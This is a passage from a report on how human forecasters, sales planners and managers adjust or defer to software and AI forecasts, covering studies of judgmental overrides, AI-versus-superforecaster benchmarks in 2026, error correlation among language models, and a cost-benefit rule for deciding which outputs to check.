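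The planners were also starting from weak software forecasts. The companies hadn't tuned the software, and at the retailer, repeating the last period's sales gave a lower average error than the software did. Planners, like weather forecasters, make smaller improvements when the forecasts they start from are better, so these old results may overstate the value of overrides today.

### Why small changes and upward changes did worse

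An override helps only if it goes in the right direction and is less than twice as large as the correction needed. At the manufacturers, the smaller half of upward changes went in the right direction 55% of the time, compared with 74% for the larger half. For downward changes, the figures were 63% and 79%. When changes go in the right direction only slightly more than half the time, a few that overshoot are enough to cancel the gain.

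Fildes and Goodwin attribute the difference to planners needing stronger reasons to make large changes. A planner who doubles a forecast will have to answer for it if she is wrong, so she usually has a solid reason, such as a confirmed order. Planners often make small changes because they have weak information and want to hedge, or because they see a cause in random movements on the sales graph. Some small changes seem intended mainly to show that the planner has done her job. A consultant told the researchers that people in review meetings change more of the forecasts they discuss early on, and approve later ones with little scrutiny once they are tired.

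Upward changes were wrong more often than downward ones, and by more. At the manufacturers, 34% of upward changes went in the wrong direction and another 32% went the right way but too far, while 28% of downward changes went in the wrong direction. Optimism is the most likely reason, because the people in the meeting who know about a promotion are often the ones who planned it. The researchers also considered whether planners were right about a rise in sales but expected it a month early. If so, a wrong upward change should seldom be followed by another wrong one, but when planners raised the forecast again in the next period, 43% of those changes were also wrong.

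Part of the gap comes from how the researchers measured error. If the forecast is 100 units and sales are 20, the error is 400% of sales. If the forecast is 20 and sales are 100, the miss is also 80 units, but the error is only 80%. Percentage errors therefore make a mistaken raise look much worse than a mistaken cut.

### How closely managers follow the software

The four-company study treats every planner's figure as a change to the software's. But a planner might ignore the software and write down a number of her own, and the archive would look much the same. Legerstee, Franses and Paap (2011), in *Do experts incorporate statistical model forecasts and should they?*, tried to tell the two apart at a pharmaceutical company based in the Netherlands. One manager in each of 36 countries received the software's forecasts and sent back their own. The data covered 1,167 products and forecasts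 one to seven months ahead, which made 7,250 series. For each series they estimated

manager's forecast = α + β × software's forecast + I.

Here α is a constant amount that the manager adds, and β is how much the manager's forecast changes for each unit change in the software's forecast. I is everything else, which the researchers call intuition, and it averages zero. A manager with α = 0 and β = 1 follows the software except for case-by-case adjustments, while one with β = 0 ignores it.

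In about 37% of the series, β was probably 1, meaning that the managers' forecasts moved one-for-one with the software's. The remaining series split almost evenly between those where managers overreacted to the software's movements and those where they followed them only in part. Very few values of β were near zero, so nearly all the managers used the software to some degree. In about a third of the series, the managers' forecasts were consistently higher than the software's.

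Whether managers should add their intuition depends on whether it predicts what the software misses. Adding it reduces the average squared error only if

2 × E[(R − β × software's forecast) × I] > Var(I),

where R is actual sales, E means the average, and Var(I) is the variance of the intuition, a measure of how much it moves around. The left side rewards changes that match the software's errors, and the right side is the price of the extra movement. Take a product for which the software is 4 units too low one month and 4 too high the next. A manager who raises the first forecast by 10 and cuts the second by 10 has the direction right both times. The left side is 2 × 40 = 80 and the right side is 100, so the changes do harm, and her errors are 6 units instead of 4.

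The condition held in only 953 series, or 13%. A regression in the same paper puts the share of series in which the managers' intuition helped much higher, at 77%. The 13% comes from the more direct test, because the regression uses correlations, which ignore how large the changes were. Managers who kept β at 1 generally did better against the software than the others. Some who used other values also did well, probably because the software's forecasts for their products were poor.

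These figures come from one company, with at most 23 months of data per series. The estimates of β also use a statistical technique whose assumptions seem to fail in many of the series, as Legerstee and colleagues partly acknowledge. The finding that managers often changed forecasts more than their information justified is therefore more reliable than any exact percentage.

### When the planner knows something the software doesn't

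The psychologist Paul Meehl described a formula that predicts whether people will go to the cinema. Even if the formula is accurate on average, anyone who knows that a particular person has just broken a leg should overrule it. Feddersen (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in Forecasting Support Systems*, applies the example to sales, where the broken leg might be a supply shortage or a planned promotion. Such a fact justifies adjusting the forecast only if it is missing from the software's data. If the software already includes the promotion, a planner who raises the forecast for it counts it twice.

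A lost customer shows how the same fact can justify an override in one month and not in a later one. Say a product sells 1,000 units a month and a customer who bought 200 of them leaves. The software uses exponential smoothing, the kind of method that the four companies mostly used, which moves the forecast part of the way towards the latest sales:

new forecast = old forecast + 0.2 × (latest sales − old forecast).

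In the first month the software still forecasts 1,000, and the planner is right to cut it to 800. As sales of 800 come in, the software's forecast falls to 960, then 928, then 902. After three months, a planner who still subtracts 200 will forecast about 702, nearly 100 too low. She needs to subtract only the part of the loss that the software's forecast doesn't yet reflect.

Supply failures are easy to miss because they corrupt the sales data. If shops run out of a product for two weeks, they may sell 500 units when customers wanted 1,000. The software treats the 500 as demand and lowers its next forecast. The sales graph shows only a decline, so a planner needs the stock records to see that the shelves were empty. She should then correct the past figure and rerun the forecast, if the software allows it, because an override fixes only one month.

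Promotions are a weaker reason to override a forecast than they used to be. *Human judgment*, a textbook chapter on demand forecasting, notes that good statistical models can now include a promotion's discount, length and advertising. It recommends that planners override a forecast only when they have facts showing that the model is incomplete. A salesperson's sense of a customer's mood may qualify because it is hard to include in a model, but it is difficult to distinguish from wishful thinking.

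Rumours are harder to judge. In an experiment by Goodwin and colleagues, which Feddersen describes, people kept acting on rumours that told them only the direction of a change and were right 62.5% of the time. If sales will be either 100 units above or 100 units below the software's forecast, and a rumour with that accuracy points upward, sales will on average be only 25 units above the forecast. In a laboratory experiment reported in *The use of contextual information in demand forecasting*, Sroginis (2021) likewise found that people stayed close to the software's forecast but reacted to overly optimistic statements.

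People override some forecasts for reasons other than accuracy. The textbook chapter describes salespeople who inflate a forecast so that the factory makes plenty of stock, and others who lower it because their sales targets depend on it. In those cases, a planner may know that the software's figure is more accurate.

### Measuring what overrides add

A company can find out whether its overrides help by keeping both forecasts and subtracting one error from the other:

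value added = error of the software's forecast − error of the planner's forecast.

A positive result means that the override helped. Consider a planner who changes ten forecasts in a month, one of them because she knows about a promotion and the other nine by a small amount that felt right:

| Products | Software | Planner | Sales | Error before | Error after | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
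| 1 with a promotion | 1,000 | 1,600 | 1,500 | 500 | 100 | +400 |
| 7 small raises | 500 each | 520 each | 480 each | 20 each | 40 each | −20 each |
| 2 small raises | 500 each | 520 each | 530 each | 30 each | 10 each | +20 each |

Seven of the ten overrides increased the error, although together the ten removed 300 units of it, an average of 30 per product. A manager who saw only that average would tell her to carry on. If she had made only the promotion change, she would have removed 400 units of error and made nine fewer decisions. The company should therefore count how many overrides helped and sort them by size, direction and reason, as well as taking an average.

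Whether planners' changes appear to help can depend on the error measure. In *Measuring forecasting accuracy*, Davydenko and Fildes (2013) examined 6,882 monthly forecasts for 412 household and personal care products, using an extended set of data from one of the four companies. Planners had changed 69% of the forecasts. Their changes raised the average percentage error from 34.5% to 37.2% but lowered the median from 25.0% to 20.0%.

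To settle the matter they divided the planner's average error in units by the software's, product by product, and combined the ratios as

average ratio = (r₁ⁿ¹ × r₂ⁿ² × …)^(1 ÷ (n₁ + n₂ + …)),

where r is a product's ratio and n is its number of changed forecasts. This is a geometric mean, which treats gains and losses evenly. If planners halve the error on one product (r = 0.5) and double it on another (r = 2), with equally many forecasts, the geometric mean is 1, meaning no change. The ordinary average would be 1.25, as if they had made things worse.

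By this measure, the planners reduced error by about 10%. Downward changes reduced it by 29% and upward ones by only 4%. Upward changes therefore still did much worse when percentage errors weren't used, though they no longer did harm on average. Only 57% of all changes, and 54% of upward ones, brought the forecast closer to actual sales. Planners made 71% of their changes upward, the direction that reduced error least.

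The ratio still gives a unit of error the same weight in either direction and for every product. A company that loses more from running out of stock than from holding too much would have to weight the errors differently.

### Bad forecasts that nobody changed

Scoring only the forecasts that planners changed misses the ones they should have changed and didn't. Where the three manufacturers' planners left the software's forecast alone, its average error was 60.5%, compared with 37.5% for repeating the last month's sales. The median error was only 13.6%, so most of these forecasts were fine, but a few were badly wrong. Planners might have caught those by checking them against last month's sales, which they could see. This resembles the omission errors of pilots and radiologists, although the data can't show whether a planner looked at those figures.

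Nike is the usual example of a company that trusted its forecasting system too much, and Feddersen lists it among the "misadventures with decision automation". In 2000 Nike began using planning software from i2 Technologies to help decide how many of each shoe to make. In February 2001 it warned investors that profits would fall short, and blamed the new system for leaving it with too many of some shoes and too few of others. Nike estimated that it lost as much as $100 million in sales.

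The cause of the stock mismatch and the profit warning is disputed. i2 replied that Nike had not followed its advice on installing the software. If i2 was right, the fault lay in how Nike had connected and adapted the system, and the forecasting method may have been sound. Neither company's explanation shows whether planners had contrary evidence, such as orders from shops, and accepted the computed figures anyway. Without evidence that they did, Nike is an example of a costly system failure but not clearly of automation bias.

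### Rules that restrict overrides or ask for reasons

In their working paper, Fildes and colleagues tested whether forbidding small changes would improve accuracy by cancelling the smallest half of the changes in forecasts they had set aside for the test. At the manufacturers, the average error after upward changes rose from 42.5% to 45.1%, and after downward changes from 29.8% to 36.0%. The median errors barely changed. Small changes often damaged accuracy, but they couldn't damage it much, and the rule also cancelled small cuts that were right. Forbidding small changes may still be worthwhile for the staff time it saves.

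Halving every change reduced the average error after upward changes from 42.5% to 38.1%, but it made downward changes less useful because planners already tended to cut too little. The most successful rule used regression to estimate how much weight each company's upward and downward changes had deserved in the past. It brought the error down to 32.9% after upward changes and 28.6% after downward ones. Yet the software's own forecasts had an error of 32.3% in the upward cases, so even this correction did no better on average than ignoring the planners' raises. Such a rule may also stop working once planners learn that a computer will shrink their changes, since they can exaggerate them.

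Researchers most often recommend requiring a reason for each change, but the four companies couldn't provide a test of this remedy. Fildes and Goodwin report a survey of 149 forecasters in which 69% claimed that their companies recorded the reasons for changes. None of the four companies did so effectively. Three had software with a place for notes, but the planners still couldn't explain their past changes from what they had written. A good record would let a planner look up how the last three promotions affected sales before estimating the effect of the next. Nigel Harvey, in Foresight's *When and How Should Statistical Forecasts be Judgmentally Adjusted?*, also advises keeping records that show whether past changes were too large or too small.

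Experiments support a stricter version, in which the planner has to break the change into parts. When Sroginis had participants assess each piece of outside information separately, they made fewer and smaller changes, and their forecasts improved. A planner who has to write "promotion, +200; competitor's price cut, −50" can't raise the forecast by 300 out of general optimism without noticing that the parts add up to only 150.

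Showing people the parts of the software's forecast had mixed results. Feddersen gave online participants Walmart sales forecasts and let them make changes. Some saw only the total, while others also saw the trend, the weekly and yearly cycles, and the effect of special events that made it up. Seeing these parts reduced harmful changes. But participants who could edit the parts did worst, and people were most satisfied with the version that hid the parts. The participants were online workers, not planners who knew the products, so the design might work better for people with training.

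Planners are often better at knowing that an event will happen than at estimating its effect on sales. In a method developed by Brau and colleagues (2023) and described in the textbook chapter, the planner therefore only marks that a special event will occur in a given period, and an algorithm estimates its effect and adjusts the forecast. The method worked surprisingly well at a large retailer. However, planners at the British retailer that Sroginis studied added events to the forecasting model too often and inconsistently. The algorithm also needs earlier events of the same kind to learn from, so planners still have to estimate the effect of a first supply failure or the loss of a major customer themselves.

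## Forecasters of world events who see machine forecasts

Forecasters of world events answer questions such as whether a central bank will cut interest rates by December or a president will still be in office next summer. They give a probability for each possible answer and can usually revise it until the question closes. Many now see a machine's probability before choosing their own.

Tournament organisers usually grade these forecasts with the Brier score, which researchers also used for the chance-of-rain forecasts. A question about world events may stay open for weeks and have several possible answers, so the full formula adds up the squared errors for all the answers and averages them over the days:

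Brier score = (1 ÷ T) × Σₜ Σᵢ (pᵢₜ − oᵢ)²,

where T is the number of days, pᵢₜ is the probability given to answer i on day t, and oᵢ is 1 for the answer that proves correct and 0 for the others. Suppose a question about a rate cut is open for ten days. A forecaster gives the cut 60% for the first five days and 90% for the last five, and the bank cuts. Each of the first five days scores (0.6 − 1)² + (0.4 − 0)² = 0.32, and each of the last five scores 0.02, so her score is 0.17. Someone who said 50% throughout would score 0.5. Many researchers count only the probability of "yes", which halves these figures, so that constant guesses of 50% score 0.25.

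### A machine forecast on the chart

IARPA, a research agency for the US intelligence services, recruited unpaid volunteers for a competition between systems that combine human and machine forecasts. In *Quantifying machine influence over human forecasters*, Abeliuk, Benjamin and colleagues (2020) studied one of these systems for about seven months. The questions were about quantities such as stock indices and exchange rates. The researchers randomly assigned volunteers to two groups. Both saw a chart of past values, and one also saw a machine forecast with a shaded band showing its uncertainty. The machine forecasts came from ARIMA, a standard statistical method that extends a series from its own past values and errors, so they took no account of the news.

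The volunteers didn't record a forecast before seeing the machine's. The researchers therefore used the forecasts of the group without the machine to estimate what the other group would have said, and fitted

final forecast = α × own view + (1 − α) × machine's forecast.

On average, volunteers gave their own forecast a weight (α) of 0.86 and the machine's a weight of 0.14. A volunteer who would have said 40% and saw a machine forecast of 80% would end up at about 46%. The pathologists in Rosbach's study gave their AI about three times as much weight.

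The more skilled half of the volunteers, with skill measured on 126 separate questions without machine forecasts, gave the machine a weight of about 0.15, compared with 0.07 for the less skilled half. The more skilled half also gave it more weight on questions where it was outperforming most people, while the less skilled half showed no clear sign of doing so. Both halves followed the machine more when its forecast was further in the direction they already leaned, and this effect was stronger among the less skilled.

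A low weight on the machine's forecast doesn't show that a volunteer was biased against the machine. One volunteer may have ignored the forecast, while another may have noticed that it didn't account for yesterday's election. Abeliuk and colleagues also say they can't separate volunteers' confidence in their own views from distrust of the machine.

A simulation using the fitted equation estimated how accuracy would change if people gave the machine more or less weight. The machine counted as good on a question if it beat more than half of the people who hadn't seen its forecast. Giving it more weight improved the simulated forecasts where it was good and worsened them where it was poor, and the losses were larger than the gains. The volunteers' heavy reliance on their own views was therefore sensible unless they had strong reason to expect the machine to do better. This result depends on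 the equation, which treats everyone in a group as moving by the same proportion.

Seeing a machine forecast can also make people less accurate, as happened with a question about the South Korean won. People who could see the machine forecast and people who could not gave similar answers at first. As the closing date approached, those without it moved towards the correct answer, while those with it stayed closer to the machine's forecast. Both groups could follow the same news and saw the same chart of past values.

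### Stated preferences and actual use

A manager probably can't find out who relies too much on machines by asking people whether they prefer human or machine advice. *Preference for human or algorithmic forecasting advice* (Himmelstein and Budescu, 2023) concluded from two studies that this preference doesn't predict whether or how people use the advice.

The difference between preference and use may also explain why studies of algorithm aversion seem to conflict. Earlier studies found that people predicting from a set of cues prefer algorithms until they get feedback on results, and then prefer human judgment. Studies in which people extend a series of past values found the opposite. Harvey and De Baets, in *Factors affecting preferences between judgmental and algorithmic forecasts*, suggest this could be because the first kind of study asked people to choose a source, while the second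 measured how far they moved their forecasts towards advice.

In a newer experiment, people moved their forecasts much further toward the advice they saw than the IARPA volunteers did. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) reports that participants who received a single piece of advice after making an initial forecast gave it a weight of 0.65 if it came from an "enterprise" AI, and 0.55 if it came from a "personal" AI or a human expert. The uncertainty is large (0.42 to 0.79 for the enterprise AI), so the experiment doesn't establish that people trusted one source more than another. When participants saw advice from both AIs together, they gave it a combined weight of 0.65 and their own first forecast 0.35. Their final forecasts were more accurate on average.

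The IARPA volunteers could look at a line on a chart or ignore it, while the later participants had just written down a number when they received advice about it. The tasks and the quality of the advice also differed. The rise from 0.14 to 0.55 or more therefore does not show that trust in AI grew between 2020 and 2026.

### Good and deliberately poor assistants

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can produce arguments for a forecast as well as the forecast itself. In an early experiment, reported in *AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger et al., 2024), 991 people answered six forecasting questions with an assistant they could consult throughout. Some participants had an assistant instructed to follow the methods of the best human forecasters. Others had one designed to be overconfident and to neglect base rates (how often similar events have happened). A control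 group had a less advanced model that gave no numerical predictions.

Both assistants improved accuracy by 24% to 28% over the control group. Without one question that disproportionately affected the results, the good assistant improved accuracy by 41% and the poor one by 29%.

It is surprising that a deliberately poor assistant helped so much. *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the experiment doesn't isolate why accuracy rose. Participants may have used the assistant's facts and discounted its confidence. They may also have known so little about the questions that even overconfident advice was better than their own first guess. This was a milder test than the experiments that gave doctors and cadets wrong answers, because an overconfident assistant can still predict the right outcome for most questions. With only six questions, the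 result also depends heavily on which ones the researchers chose.

*Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting* (2026) describes an experiment with 26 teams of three from Berkeley, California, 14 of which had access to one of four language models. The researcher sorted the people with access into "Automators", who adopted the model's answer with little added reasoning, "Validators", who used it to check an earlier guess, and "Cyborgs", who went back and forth with it. The paper's main conclusion is that people's own abilities predicted accuracy and the models' test scores didn't. But 14 teams shared among four models are too few to rule out a difference between the models. The participants also chose their own styles, so if Validators do well, it may be because abler people like to check.

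### AI systems and the best human forecasters in 2026

How much a forecaster should defer to a machine depends on how good the machine is, and machines have improved quickly. Metaculus, an online forecasting platform, runs tournaments for people and for bots (automated forecasters built on language models). Between January and April 2026, it compared a team of leading bots with ten professional forecasters on 99 questions. The bots couldn't see the professionals' answers. The professionals won by an average of 1.25 points a question, a difference that could be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had won by an average of 20.03 points a question.

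The professionals did better on 64% of the questions in 2026, but many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals still finished above every bot.

On September 5, 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth. According to the Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, the winner's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it. The people who enter the cup aren't necessarily the world's best forecasters, and its questions cover only about the next four months.

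ForecastBench, another continuing test, compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with exceptional records in earlier tournaments. In July 2026, its organisers announced in the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that several systems had become statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. For the leading system, from Cassi AI, the test of equal accuracy gave a p-value of 0.41, which is consistent with equal accuracy but does not show that the two are equal.

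The human forecasts date from a single round in July 2024, and the Institute uses statistics to extend the comparison to later questions. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objects in *Not So Fast* that the forecasters in that round worked largely alone and hardly updated their answers, whereas superforecasters normally discuss and revise theirs. Good Judgment has a commercial interest, but the objection is fair. The Institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

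Half of ForecastBench's questions come from prediction markets and forecasting platforms, and many entrants see the current price, which is roughly the probability that the market's users have settled on. A system can therefore score well by repeating it. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous and unreviewed analysis, worked out how well. The benchmark converts Brier scores to an index,

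index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100,

on which constant guesses of 50% score 50 and perfect foresight scores 100.

| Forecaster, on market questions | Index |
|---|---|
| ForecastBench's own basic models, without the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who repeats the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi AI's system | 76.6 |

The basic models would have done better if they had copied the market price exactly instead of adjusting it, just as the planners made good sales forecasts worse with small changes. Superforecasters also had the price, and both they and Cassi's system appear to have improved on it. Dominus found that 442 of 527 entries did significantly worse than the market, but the market price in that comparison was ten days newer than the one in the question.

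AI forecasts still deserve less trust on some kinds of question. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that researchers at the Institute believe AI is still worse than top superforecasters at conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash. FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, had expert forecasters examine the reasoning of AI systems for *Evaluating strategic reasoning in forecasting agents*. The systems' main failures were in judging what political and business leaders want and whether those leaders will carry out their stated plans.

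### Checking the inputs to a probability

When an AI forecasts about as well as the best people, a forecaster who lowers its 70% to 60% by feel will probably gain little. But she doesn't need to be the better forecaster to check whether it answered the right question using current facts. *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a summary of Metaculus's research, includes bot makers' reports of systems that confused dates or units, or mistook an open question for a resolved one and gave a near-certain answer. One bot lost 80 points on a single question because of a units error. These reports don't show how common such mistakes are, but a person can find many of them in a few minutes.

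One question in the cup that the AI won was whether a hantavirus outbreak would affect at least five people who weren't passengers on the MV Hondius. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30 days remain and an AI puts the chance at 92%. It explains that health officials have confirmed 11 cases, the number has been rising, the threshold is only five, and a prediction market on the outbreak stands at about 90%. The explanation is clear and all its facts are true.

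The forecaster starts with the resolution rule, which defines what counts as "yes". The rule excludes passengers, so the total of 11 is the wrong number. She opens the health agency's bulletin that the AI cited and finds that the patients were nine passengers, a nurse and a crew member. After confirming that the rule doesn't treat crew as passengers, she counts two cases, three fewer than a "yes" requires.

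She then sees that the bulletin is ten days old, so she searches for a newer one and finds that it also gives two. An AI may have missed a later bulletin even if it searched for one. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) reports that AI forecasters can't always read web pages that people can.

Next she works out a base rate. The two cases occurred over 40 days, or 0.05 a day, which would mean 1.5 more in the next 30. If cases arrive independently at that rate, the Poisson formula gives the chance of at least three:

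1 − e^(−1.5) × (1 + 1.5 + 1.5² ÷ 2) ≈ 0.19.

This figure is rough because it is based on two cases and because infections tend to cluster, which makes several at once more likely than the formula assumes. Quarantine would make infections less likely. She might reasonably say anything from 10% to 30%, but she has no grounds for 92%.

The market price of 90% also seems to support the AI. When she opens the market, she finds that its rule requires at least 12 cases, including passengers. With 11 confirmed and the number rising, 90% is a sensible price for that question. The AI's case count and the market price are both about the wrong group of people, so neither is good evidence for her question.

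These are Brier scores that count only the probability of "yes", and lower is better. If the outbreak stops short of five cases, the AI's 92% scores 0.85 and her 19% scores 0.04. If three more people do fall ill, the AI scores 0.01 and she scores 0.66, but her forecast was still the better one on the evidence available.

A market with the right rule would have been harder to interpret, because an AI forecast close to its price could be a copy of that price or an independent estimate. Good Judgment notes that forecasts from GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown. Dominus rightly warns that a forecast's resemblance to a price doesn't show how the system produced it. The forecaster can look for prices among the AI's sources or, if she controls what it receives, run the AI again without them. If the forecast changes a lot, she shouldn't count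 the AI and the market as separate opinions.

The base rate deserves attention even when the rule is clear. Among prize-winning bots in autumn 2025, 40% of the top 15 calculated base rates rigorously, according to a survey of their makers, compared with 7% of the lower half. This is a correlation, and careful makers probably did other things well too.

### What copying does to a crowd's average

Forecasting platforms average many people's answers, as meteorologists average several models, because different errors partly cancel. If the forecasters all read the same AI forecast and their answers are all too high because of it, averaging doesn't remove that error.

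To see how much it matters, suppose that each of n forecasters has errors with variance σ², and that the errors of any two have correlation ρ. The variance of their sum contains n variances of σ² and n(n − 1) covariances of ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

variance of average error = σ² × [ρ + (1 − ρ) ÷ n].

The second term shrinks as more people join, but the first doesn't. With σ² set to 1, the results are:

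| Forecasters | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.2 | ρ = 0.77 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.47 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.10 | 0.28 | 0.79 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.77 |

In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) asked three language models from different companies to forecast 568 questions that had already resolved. The average correlation between their errors was 0.77. Earlier research cited by Spiro gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for people. If the errors of a hundred forecasters were correlated at 0.77, together they would provide only about as much information as 1.3 independent forecasters.

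The comparison with people is probably exaggerated. Spiro defines an error as the forecast probability minus the outcome, so two people who sensibly say 50% for each of the same hundred coin tosses have perfectly matching errors, although neither has made a mistake. The models are also old, and some had probably been trained on a few of the answers, though leaving out the suspect questions hardly changed the result. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) also found that the predictions of the strongest 2025 models were tightly correlated. Grok 4 ranked third in individual accuracy, but it was the hardest model to replace in an average because its predictions differed most from the others'.

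Copying can look worthwhile to each person and still harm the group. Take 100 people whose errors have a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.2, and an AI that is exactly as accurate as one of them but makes independent errors. If everyone moves halfway to the AI's forecast, each person's error variance falls from 1 to 0.5. But the average of their forecasts is now half the crowd's old average and half the AI's forecast, so its variance rises:

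(0.5² × 0.208) + (0.5² × 1) ≈ 0.30,

up from 0.21. The AI has as much influence as all 100 people together. If its error variance were only 0.2, the same copying would lower the crowd's figure to about 0.10. Copying therefore does harm when the AI is no better than the individuals, and can help when it is much better. An organiser who collects people's own forecasts before showing them the AI's can choose the AI's weight afterwards, instead of leaving it to their habits.

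The IARPA volunteers moved only about a seventh of the way towards the machine's forecasts, but their own forecasts still became more alike, with a variance of 0.052 when they could see the machine's and 0.073 when they couldn't. Spiro looked for a similar influence on Metaculus by testing whether the community's forecasts moved towards the language models' answers after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Once he allowed for everyone moving towards the truth, he found no significant effect. But he measured the later forecasts from February 2023, when few people can have been using such tools for forecasting, and the test had only about a 23% chance of detecting an effect of the size he estimated.

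The variance formula also leaves out any error that all the forecasters share on average. Spiro's three models overestimated the chance of "yes" by 7 to 14 percentage points, and averaging them would leave an overestimate of about 11.

Adding a different model can help more than adding another copy of the same one. In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds* (2025), forecasts improved when three different models reviewed one another's answers, but not when all three were the same model. Adding different models helps only up to a point. In Metaculus's 2026 tournament, teams of the best two to ten bots did somewhat better against the professionals than the top bot alone, but larger teams, which included weaker bots, did worse.

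## Choosing what to check and how to check it

A forecaster can find a wrong case count or a missing warm layer in a few minutes, but she doesn't have time to check every output. Which ones she should check depends on how good the guidance is, whether she has information that it doesn't include, how much work a check takes, and how soon she will learn the outcome.

### The cases compared

| Case | Quality of the guidance | What the expert may know that it lacks | Cost of a check | When the outcome arrives |
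|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tonight's snowfall | Good on average, poor near freezing | New balloon, aircraft and radar reports | Minutes | Next morning |
| Temperature in 4–7 days | About as good as forecasters' own | Usually little | Minutes for a town, too long for a whole map | Within a week |
| Severe-storm index | Sensitive to small moisture errors | Dewpoints from the last hour | Minutes | Within hours, though no instrument measures the index |
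| AI reading of a medical image | Varies with the source of the image | Details in the image itself | A second look | Often only after further tests |
| Sales of one product | Often weak | Promotions, lost customers, empty shelves | Minutes for a product, too long for thousands | A month or more |
| World events | Close to the best people | The exact question, the newest facts | Minutes to an hour | Weeks or months |

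In all of these jobs, the best reason to intervene is knowing a fact that the guidance lacks. Leaving guidance alone had mixed results. Unedited blend temperatures were about as accurate as forecasters' own, but the sales forecasts that manufacturers' planners left alone had a larger average error than forecasts that simply repeated last month's sales. Accepting output unread is much safer when somebody else is testing it. The Weather Service tests and repairs its blend, but the companies hadn't tuned their software.

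Weather forecasters usually learn the outcome within days and planners within a month or so, yet planners who had wrongly raised a forecast were often wrong again when they next raised it. Quick results help little if nobody has recorded why the forecast changed. The outcome itself can also be uncertain. Jascourt and Bua show three maps of rainfall over the same 24 hours. All three were made from observations, but they differ so much that a forecast could look right on one and wrong on another.

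As model output improves, there are fewer errors to find, but people also become less alert when a system is nearly always right. High average accuracy doesn't rule out serious errors, since some of the bots that compete with professional forecasters have confused dates and units. Whether to check therefore depends more on the chance of a serious error than on average accuracy.

### A rule for deciding

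The following rule is this report's own construction. It is ordinary cost-benefit arithmetic, and nobody has tested it on working forecasters. Check an output when

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × H,

where

- p is the chance that the output contains a serious error;
- d is the chance that the check finds and fixes such an error;
- L is the loss that fixing it avoids;
- c is the cost of the check;
- f is the chance that the person checking spoils a sound output;
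- H is the harm from spoiling it.

The left side is the average gain from checking, and the right side is what people lose by checking, including the damage they do when they "correct" something that was right. L, c and H must be in the same unit, such as dollars or hours of work.

Suppose p is 2%, d is 0.6, L is 100, c is 0.5, f is 0.05 and H is 20. The expected gain from checking is 0.02 × 0.6 × 100 = 1.2, and the expected loss is 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.05 × 20 = 1.48. The loss is larger than the gain, so the forecaster should accept the output without checking.

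Now suppose she notices a warning cue, such as a disagreement between the model's first hours and current observations. If the cue appears in 50% of faulty outputs and 10% of sound ones, Bayes' theorem gives the new chance of an error:

p = (0.02 × 0.5) ÷ (0.02 × 0.5 + 0.98 × 0.1) ≈ 9.3%.

The gain rises to about 5.6 and the price falls slightly, to 1.4, so she should check. Over 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are faulty, three policies compare as follows:

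| Policy | Checks | Loss avoided | Cost of checks | Harm to sound outputs | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Check everything | 1,000 | 1,200 | 500 | 980 | −280 |
| Check when the cue appears | 108 | 600 | 54 | 98 | +448 |

Even the best of these policies misses 14 of the 20 faults, 10 because the cue never appeared and 4 because the check failed.

Checking everything does badly mainly because it harms sound outputs, so the most useful improvement may be to make checks less harmful. If the forecaster changes an output only when she finds evidence against it, f might fall from 5% to 1%. The loss from checking would then be about 0.7, and checking would be worthwhile even without a cue. Adjusting by feel does badly under the same rule because it has a low chance of fixing a real error and a high chance of spoiling a good forecast.

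A formula that people use every day deserves a check sooner than a single forecast. With the original numbers, each use adds 1.2 to the gain and 0.98 to the possible harm, but the 0.5 for checking counts only once. From the third use onward, the total gain exceeds the possible harm and the checking combined. For the same reason, a fault in a national blend is worth more effort than a fault in one town's forecast.

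### Estimating the chance of an error

Setting the two sides equal gives the value of p at which checking starts to pay:

p = (c + f × H) ÷ (d × L + f × H).

With the numbers above, this is about 2.5%. The forecaster only needs a good idea of whether p is above or below that level.

A forecaster can use the archive of past model output to estimate how often the model makes serious errors. She decides what counts as serious, perhaps a snowfall error of more than four inches, and counts how often it happened. Two serious errors in 100 outputs suggest a rate of 2%, but with so small a sample the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2% to 7%. She would need about 120 outputs without a serious error to be reasonably sure that the rate is below 2.5%, and more if many of them came from the same storm, because those could share one mistake.

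An archive also reflects the version that produced it, so a forecaster should assume a higher p after any major change until the new version has a record. The National Blend, for example, needed repairs in June and July 2026 after its May upgrade. A forecaster should also assume a higher p for derived quantities. If an index has four inputs, each with an independent 2% chance of a serious error, the chance that at least one has such an error is 1 − 0.98⁴, or about 8%.

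Outcomes are less useful for checking probability forecasts. If an AI gives an event a 92% chance and the event doesn't happen, the AI may not have made a mistake. For these forecasts, an office can instead count faults in the inputs, such as the wrong resolution rule or an old bulletin.

A cue looks better than it is when people count only the faults they find when it appears. In the example, staff who check only the 108 flagged outputs may conclude that the cue catches every fault, although half of the faults are among the 892 outputs that nobody opened. They also can't learn how often the cue appears in sound outputs unless they record the flagged outputs that turn out to be sound.

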